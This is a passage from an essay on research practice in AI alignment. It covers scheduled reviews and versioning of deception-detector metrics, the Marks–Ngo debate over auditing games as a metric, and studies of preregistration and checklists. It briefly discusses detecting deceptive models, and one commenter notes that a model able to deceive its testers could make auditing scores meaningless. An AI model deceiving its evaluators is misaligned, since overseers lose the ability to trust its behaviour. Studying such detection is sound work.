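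Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published a schedule meant to prevent a related problem, in which researchers on exploratory projects wander for months. In these projects, researchers follow their curiosity before they have a proxy task.

At least once every few days, the researchers are supposed to stop and ask what the big idea is, whether they have found anything interesting, and whether they are stuck on a tangent. They set the length of the exploration in advance. Google DeepMind aims to have good evidence within two weeks about whether a direction is working, and to drop it if nothing looks promising. When the time is up, the researchers check in, ideally with someone outside the project, and try to show that their insights help with some proxy task. If they have no insights yet and want to continue, they can extend once, again with a time limit.

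Google DeepMind calls two weeks ambitious and allows more time when experiments are slow, such as in designing new model architectures. It also suggests that sceptics think of the limit as a "check in after two weeks". Researchers can then decide to continue with a hard problem for as long as they keep having ideas or making progress. The rule against a second extension is rightly stricter, because without it people could keep extending the limit indefinitely.

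A team that already has a metric needs less frequent reviews, since a definition seldom goes out of date in two weeks. It still needs to schedule them, because no particular day ever seems to call for a review. Each small rise in the detector's score looked like good news, and anyone who proposed a review then would have seemed to be accusing their colleagues of something. Setting the date in advance lets a team hold a review without anyone having to make that accusation.

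Reviewing a definition only when something feels wrong also introduces a bias, because teams question the definition when the score falls but not when it rises. If they then fix only the faults that lower the score, it will gradually rise even if the detector stays the same. A team that reviews its definition every three months, regardless of the score, will also look for faults that inflate it.

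Reviewing too often also causes problems. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, an article on psychiatric classification, cites the psychiatrists Jablensky and Kendell on why diagnostic manuals go so long between editions. Frequent revisions can hamper research, damage the field's credibility and leave clinicians struggling to absorb the changes. AI models change too quickly for a safety team to wait that long, but the team can keep its definition fixed between reviews. Suggested improvements go on a list for the next review, unless a flaw in the current definition could affect a decision before then. The team should bring the review forward if a new generation of models arrives or somebody wants to use the score for a new purpose.

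### Changing a metric without excusing a bad result

A team that is allowed to revise its definition can use that freedom to explain away any disappointing result. If a deception detector does badly on role-play, the team can decide that role-play was never deception. That decision might even be right, which makes it hard for outsiders to object.

The effect can be large even when every definition is defensible. Suppose a team is choosing among five definitions, and the detector's scores under them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.05. The same detector has an expected score of 0.80 if the team picks a definition before seeing the scores, but about 0.86 if the team sees them first and picks the definition that gives the highest.

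The simplest remedy is to give each definition a version number and a date, and to label every published score with the version it used. Readers can then see, for example, that a definition changed two weeks after a bad result. Wallach and colleagues similarly ask that measurements always come with clear descriptions of the concept, the instruments and the checks on validity.

The team should also report scores on the old and new versions of the test set together. Suppose version 1 has 1,000 false statements and 1,000 honest replies, and the current detector catches 95% of the false statements and passes 95% of the honest replies. Version 2 adds 500 misleading truths, of which the detector catches only 100. The detector therefore catches 1,050 of 1,500 deceptive replies, or 70%, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.825. The team then trains a new detector that catches 93% of the false statements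 and 60% of the misleading truths, and passes the same share of honest replies.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current detector | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| New detector | 0.94 | 0.885 |

If the team published only the current detector's score on version 1 and the new detector's score on version 2, readers would see a drop from 0.95 to 0.885 and conclude that detection had got worse. With all four numbers, they can see that the new detector is slightly worse at catching false statements and much better at catching misleading truths. Readers could also tell from the same table if a team had made its test easier, because the old detector's score would rise too. Running an old detector on a new test set usually takes little work, so teams have little reason to omit the result.

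The remaining remedy is to write down the reasons for a change before anyone calculates the new score. Alexandrova and Haybron argue that researchers should take the theoretical questions seriously, ideally before they test an instrument, because otherwise they risk settling on whichever measure is most convenient or best suits their own views. For the same reason, people in the review session sorted the cases without seeing the detector's output.

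This protection is only partial, because a team that knows its detector well can guess how a change will affect the score. For example, a team that has seen the detector miss true but misleading statements knows that leaving them out would raise the score. It therefore helps if the colleague from another project also sorts the cases, and if the person responsible for undetected lies must approve any change that makes the test easier.

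### Whether metrics should guide alignment research

A team that schedules reviews of its metric assumes that it should have a metric between reviews. Sam Marks of Anthropic and Richard Ngo argued in August 2025 about whether alignment researchers should organize their work around a metric.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks compares alignment with fields such as model architecture design, where researchers agree on a number to improve. They could game that number, but he observes that they mostly don't. Alignment researchers have no such number, and he thinks this causes several problems. Newcomers don't know what to work on. People argue about which approaches are succeeding because they can't measure success, and a few influential researchers end up setting the direction. Researchers may learn how well a project did only from the reception of its paper.

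Marks proposes to judge auditing tools by how much they help AI agents in auditing games. He expects that most people who work on model diffing (finding out how two versions of a model differ) would test a technique by trying it on some models and seeing whether the results look right. He would rather give the technique to an auditing agent and see whether the agent more often discovers, for instance, that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned.

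Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms, because the greatest scientific advances introduce new concepts, and no existing score can compare these with the old ones. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had chosen a number to improve, they would have lost most of the progress that followed, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. He sees several of the problems on Marks's list as signs of health. Junior researchers, he thinks, ought to be unsure what to work on because the field is confusing, and making them more confident would make their research worse. He wants them to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than optimize proxies that somebody else designed.

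Marks and Ngo agree on more than this exchange suggests. In the discussion under *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Ngo wrote that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people, and Marks strongly agreed. Marks added that badly chosen problems are also worse than none, and that he had called only for developing this metric, not for metrics in general. Both also dislike deference. Marks wants a shared measure so that researchers depend less on the opinions of a few leaders, and Ngo wants researchers to trust their own judgement and the evidence over any consensus.

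They still disagree about whether anyone can yet state a metric good enough to guide many people's work. Marks believes that success in auditing games could become one. Ngo expects any proxy for alignment to be bad because of the nature of the problem. Marks pointed out that this argument would count against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a number, and that Ngo had given no specific reason to think auditing games a bad choice. Ngo partly agreed. He thinks that researchers should keep track of unsolved problems, but that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which of them it will solve.

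They also differ on how to tell whether an insight is real. Marks thinks a great way is to solve a problem that nobody else can, as physicists did in 1945 when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than their predecessors would have thought possible. Ngo looks for powerful new predictions in general, and considers work towards a prediction chosen in advance to be engineering. One commenter sided with Marks, arguing that alignment is an engineering goal that happens to need some science. The commenter added that when results are hard to check, researchers who rely on their own judgement get little correction from reality, so a way of making progress easier to verify is very valuable.

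Later work gives some support to both Marks and Ngo. *AuditBench* comes much closer to the standard test beds that Marks said were missing, and it showed that some tools that seemed informative didn't help an auditing agent. Researchers who trusted their own judgement could easily have kept those tools. But the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the flaws in the test models. Somebody has to decide which test models best resemble a dangerous one, and that takes the kind of understanding Ngo wants people to pursue.

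Marks's case is therefore most convincing for comparing tools on flaws that researchers already know how to plant, and Ngo's for work where people don't yet know what they are looking for. A commenter who shared some of Ngo's doubts suggested that researchers make a habit of keeping open the hypothesis that they aren't measuring what they think they are, which would suit either kind of work. For example, they may be describing a model's internal activity in the wrong terms, in which case all their tools could miss dangerous patterns.

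Another commenter distinguished metrics that can direct research today from those that will still work when models pose a serious risk. Success in auditing games might work as a metric now but fail later, because a model that can reliably deceive its testers could make the score meaningless. Marks expects that the test beds will need rebuilding as models and training methods change, so researchers who adopted his metric would have to keep reviewing it too.

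## What studies in other sciences show about written plans and checklists

Several of the practices described so far depend on a written record, such as a target statement, a list of signs of failure or a dated definition. In alignment research, the case for these records rests mainly on reasoning and the experience of a few teams. Psychologists and medical researchers have used similar plans and checklists for longer, and some have tested whether these improve research.

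### What would count as evidence

If an AI company required target statements for a year and its research turned out well, it would have learned little about whether the statements helped, because the research might have gone just as well without them. The company would need to compare these projects with similar ones that had no statement.

Such a study would also need to compare a meaningful outcome, such as how often detectors that passed their tests went on to catch lies in new situations. Counting how many teams completed the form would measure only compliance, since a team can complete every part of a target statement and then spend six months on a detector that reacts to the prompt rather than to lying.

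Self-selection could still mislead the company. If careful researchers are more likely to write plans, research with plans will look better even if the plans have no effect. Random assignment solves this problem, and comparing projects within one organization reduces it.

Studies of preregistration rarely have all these features. Most compare how often studies with and without a public plan report positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis. Researchers without a plan can try several analyses and report the one that supports their hypothesis (p-hacking), or present a pattern they noticed in the data as something they had predicted. Both practices inflate the share of positive results. A very high share is suspicious, as Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, because researchers commonly design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting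 a real effect. Even if every hypothesis were true, about 20% of such studies would fail to support theirs.

The share of positive results is only a proxy for validity. It also falls when researchers test less plausible hypotheses, which doesn't make their work more valid.

### Plans that nobody has to approve

In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others. All the preregistered studies had earned a badge or prize for having a plan. The researchers matched each one with a paper from the same year that cited many of the same works.

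| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size, on a correlation scale | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Reported p-values with an error that changed the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Only the differences in power analyses and sample sizes were statistically significant. A power analysis works out how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Many preregistration templates call for one, so the plans may have improved mainly what the templates cover. Researchers who choose to preregister may also tend to collect larger samples anyway.

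These results don't rule out a modest benefit. If 68% of results are positive without a plan, the 99% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 79% with a plan. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups, which could have hidden a real difference. In the preregistered papers they counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan, but in the others they counted nearly every result, including some that the authors may never have predicted.

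Bennett and colleagues found a small difference when they examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Among papers that stated a hypothesis, 45.5% of the preregistered ones fully supported it, compared with 56.7% of the rest. Preregistered papers were also almost twice as likely to report no support (28.4% against 14.8%). Many of the plans can't have constrained the researchers much, because 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had either a different hypothesis or none in the original plan.

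Drug trials provide better evidence that filing a plan helps. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) compared trials registered by the day they started with trials registered later, using 4,810 trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. If researchers p-hack or withhold disappointing results, an unusual number of results should fall just past the threshold for statistical significance. They found this excess in the main outcomes of trials registered late, but not in those of trials registered on time.

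Decker and Ottaviani also found the difference when they compared trials with the same sponsor, so more honest companies registering on time probably isn't the whole explanation. They don't claim to have proved that registration was the cause, and teams within a company may differ. A trial with no sign of p-hacking may still have measured the wrong thing.

The detail in a plan may matter more than filing it. Decker and Ottaviani cite a study by Brodeur and colleagues, which found that preregistration alone made no difference to signs of p-hacking in economics experiments, but that experiments with a complete analysis plan showed fewer of them.

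### Plans that somebody reviews first

In a Registered Report, a journal's reviewers assess the question, theory and methods before the research takes place, and the journal accepts the study at that point (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared such reports with ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, according to a summary by Wiseman and Watt (2026) in *Study preregistration*.

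Studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect can't honestly produce 96% positive results. The 44% is easier to believe, because it is the share we would expect if 52% of the hypotheses were true and false ones passed the test 5% of the time: (0.80 × 0.52) + (0.05 × 0.48) = 0.44. But researchers may prefer Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, since they can publish whatever they find. That preference would widen the gap between the two figures even if review had no effect on how they worked.

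Wiseman and Watt studied parapsychology, the search for psychic abilities. The field is useful here because those abilities probably don't exist, which makes it a little like a planted case. If there is nothing to find, studies should support only about 5% of their hypotheses.

Since 2012 a registry at the University of Edinburgh has reviewed plans for parapsychology experiments. Its administrators ask for revisions to almost every plan, and researchers can't change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. In experiments with reviewed plans, the results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in experiments without plans in the same journals. If psychic abilities don't exist, the reviewed studies had far fewer false positives than the others but still about three times as many as chance would produce.

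The group with plans includes results that researchers posted to the registry without publishing, whereas the other group contains only published papers, so part of the gap may come from negative results that never reached a journal. Only 38 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted results. Watt also helped found the registry.

Wiseman and Watt also summarize two psychology comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and Toth and colleagues (2021), that mixed Registered Reports with plans nobody had reviewed. The gaps they found are between the extremes:

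| Comparison | Review of the plan before the study | Positive with a plan | Positive without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | By a journal | 44% | 96% |
| Wiseman and Watt | By the registry | 16% | 46.6% |
| Toth and colleagues | In some cases | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | In some cases | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | None | 69% | 68% |

These studies chose and counted hypotheses in different ways, so the sizes of the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, the pattern fits Wiseman and Watt's view that registries reduce bad practice only if the plans are public and somebody scrutinizes them.

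Review beforehand might succeed where a filed plan does not, for three reasons. Reviewers can object to a vague plan while the researchers can still fix it. They have also read the plan closely, so they are better placed to notice when the finished paper departs from it. And a promise to publish removes much of the reward for a positive result. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, blame a distorted literature on publication decisions based on results. The Edinburgh registry does not promise publication, so review may be worth having even without that promise.

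The lie-detector team could adopt both parts of this arrangement. Before anyone collects replies, whoever is accountable for undetected lies could approve the target statement, and the company could agree to publish the result whatever it is.

### What happens to a plan afterwards

A plan can restrain researchers only if they follow it or disclose their changes. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first papers that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017. They had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

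Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the authors didn't fully disclose. These changes most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies).

Many changes to a study's written plan are harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake and reported this. But choosing which participants to exclude can affect the result, and readers can't judge a change unless the researchers report it.

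Later studies have found much the same. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of brain-wave research in which only 15 of 92 published studies fully followed their plans, even though the search included Registered Reports. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes they expect to be unimportant, and he doesn't suspect fraud. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, an assessment of 300 studies, also reports frequent undisclosed changes, and plans that often lacked methodological detail.

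A well-known problem in medicine is outcome switching, in which researchers report different outcomes from those they registered. For example, they might register heart attacks as a trial's main outcome and then emphasize blood pressure. Switching is tempting because trials often record many outcomes. If a useless drug were tested on 12 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one looking statistically significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

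Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks and found discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes in 58. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes affected each trial's conclusions, and they counted even a single missing secondary outcome as a discrepancy. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

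All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows authors to change outcomes as long as they say so and give reasons. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results.

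Peer reviewers often don't look at a trial's registered plan. In a survey by Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, only 34.3% of people who had recently reviewed a clinical trial said they had examined its registry entry. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested whether giving reviewers this information would improve agreement between registered and published outcomes. Thirteen medical journals began providing it at different times, in random order. The estimated agreement was 6 percentage points lower with the information, with a 90% confidence interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. The interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement, but the result gives no reason to expect one.

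### Asking authors to complete a checklist

Checklists have been tested more directly than plans. Reports of animal experiments often omit important details, such as whether the people who assessed the animals knew which ones had received the treatment. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a report should contain. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether authors report more of the listed items when a journal asks them for a completed checklist.

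*PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to its normal process or to a group whose authors were asked for the checklist, with the page where each item appeared. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, then scored the 672 accepted papers on 38 items.

The form was returned for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, but no paper in either group met all the guidelines. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Only one item clearly improved, the description of the animals' living conditions, which rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Reporting of blinded assessment hardly differed, at 18.8% without the checklist and 19.2% with it. Authors can quickly add the animals' diet and lighting to a finished paper, but they may be reluctant to report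 that nobody blinded the assessors.

Nobody at *PLOS ONE* compared the completed checklists with the papers. Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no effect without such a check. They also favour shorter lists of items that people can apply consistently. Their trained assessors agreed no more often than chance on whether a paper explicitly stated the unit of analysis for a statistical test.

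Checklists seem to work better when people use them to check someone else's work. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that trained junior researchers with a checklist tool detected poorly reported trials more accurately than journals' usual review process did. Hair and colleagues also cite an improvement in reporting at ten *Nature* journals after those journals began requiring authors to complete a different checklist when they first revised a paper. That evidence comes from a comparison with other journals, not from random assignment, so another change at the *Nature* journals may explain the improvement. All these studies measured how fully authors described their research, which is easier to improve than the research itself.

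### A checklist for AI benchmarks

In AI research, Bean and colleagues have proposed a checklist that directly addresses validity. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about half the papers offered evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Without these, readers often can't tell whether one model outscored another by chance.

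Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a few items to tick:

1. Define the concept, including what the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that concept, for example by testing separately whether models can follow the answer format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task, including small changes of wording that are known to trip up models.
4. When reusing a dataset, explain its weaknesses and report what has changed.
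5. Test whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the models' errors to see whether they come from the concept or from something else.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the concept.

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its creators described clearly what they were testing and wrote new questions instead of reusing old ones. But they did not analyse the models' errors, and Bean and colleagues would have liked them to add a set of secret questions. Models later did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original questions, or similar ones, were in their training data. Bean and colleagues used the checklist to identify a real weakness, but they had the benefit of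 hindsight.

In their review, Bean and colleagues measured how many papers follow good practice. They did not compare benchmarks built with and without their checklist, or test whether benchmarks that satisfy more items better predict a model's behaviour. A paper can contain a careful definition and a good justification even if its test mostly measures something else, as Desai and colleagues suspected of BBQ. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing usefulness when they used a checklist to repair a cybersecurity benchmark and removed a large error, but they studied only one benchmark and had no comparison group.

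Bean and colleagues suggest that researchers use the list early in the design and publish it as an appendix, explaining any item they skip. Starting early makes sense because a team can still change its questions then, whereas the *PLOS ONE* authors had already finished their experiments. The appendix will probably achieve little unless somebody compares it with the benchmark.

### What carries over to alignment research

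Preregistration protects mainly against choosing what to report after seeing the results. The lie-detector team would be doing this if it reported the best of 20 reruns or redefined deception after a bad score. The studies of written plans apply fairly directly to such cases.

These findings apply much less to the fault that worries the team most. The team could register its test set, cut-off and formula, follow the plan perfectly, and still have a detector that reacts only to the prompt. Landy and colleagues found that a result can hold up every time with one set of materials and disappear with another. A plan that specifies only one set won't reveal this. A target statement goes further than most preregistrations because it lists observations that would count against the metric. None of these studies tested a document of that kind, so neither their weak results nor their better ones show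 whether target statements work.

The findings about people's behaviour probably apply better to alignment research. Psychologists, doctors and sports scientists all departed from public plans without saying so, and private plans are even easier to ignore. Alignment researchers often work faster and with less outside review, so they are unlikely to be more disciplined.

Timing is a bigger difficulty in AI research. The results of a drug trial don't exist until patients enrol, but alignment researchers often test existing models on public datasets and may have run a small version of the experiment before writing the plan. A registry can prove when they filed the plan, but not which results they had already seen. The lie-detector team could avoid this problem by committing to its analysis before a new model becomes available, or before a colleague hands over planted cases that the team has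 never tested.

Alignment researchers have an advantage in checking whether they followed a plan. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours to assess each trial by hand. The lie-detector team could write its exclusion rules, cut-off and matched-prompt test into code before the experiment. The code's history would record any change, though somebody would still have to read that history.

Registered Reports depend on an editor who can promise publication. Many alignment results appear in blog posts and company reports, which have no such editor. A company can make the promise itself, but it may later be reluctant to publish bad news about its own product. The promise would be more credible if an outside organization held a copy of the plan and expected to receive the results.

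### What plans and checklists cost

The delay depends on who does the checking. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, requesting a checklist increased the median time between submission and the assignment of an editor from 9 days to 13. The preregistered psychology papers in the matched comparison took no longer to get through journal review than the others. Review before the study causes a longer delay because researchers have to wait for approval before they begin. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, describes a range of options that balance rigour and control of bias against flexibility and timing. For a short alignment project, an afternoon's review by a colleague from another team may be a reasonable compromise.

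Rigidity is harder to measure. Decker and Ottaviani mention the concern that sticking strictly to plans could discourage researchers from following up unexpected observations, or from running some experiments at all. Sometimes a plan turns out to be impossible to follow, or clearly worse than an alternative, once the data arrive.

Bennett and colleagues dealt with this well in their own preregistered study. They had planned to compare four groups of journals, ranked by citations, but found too few articles in the lowest group. They merged it with the group above, explained why, and published the original four-group analysis in a supplement. A plan handled this way lets researchers do a better analysis as long as they also report the original result.

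False assurance may be the most serious harm. An editor at *PLOS ONE* who saw a completed checklist could have assumed that the paper followed the guidelines, but a typical paper met fewer than half of them. Readers of the five medical journals could have made a similar mistake about CONSORT. Preregistered psychology papers also averaged slightly more citations than the matched papers (18.3 against 15.1), although van den Akker and colleagues found no evidence that preregistration had prevented p-hacking. The preregistration badge may not explain the extra citations, since these papers also tended to appear in more prominent journals.

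A manager who sees a completed target statement next to the lie-detector team's 0.95 might trust the score more, even though nobody has run the matched-prompt test. A box labelled "tested on matched prompts" makes this mistake easy. The team could instead leave spaces for the score on that test, the date, and the name of the person outside the team who checked it. An empty space would show the manager that the test still had to be done.
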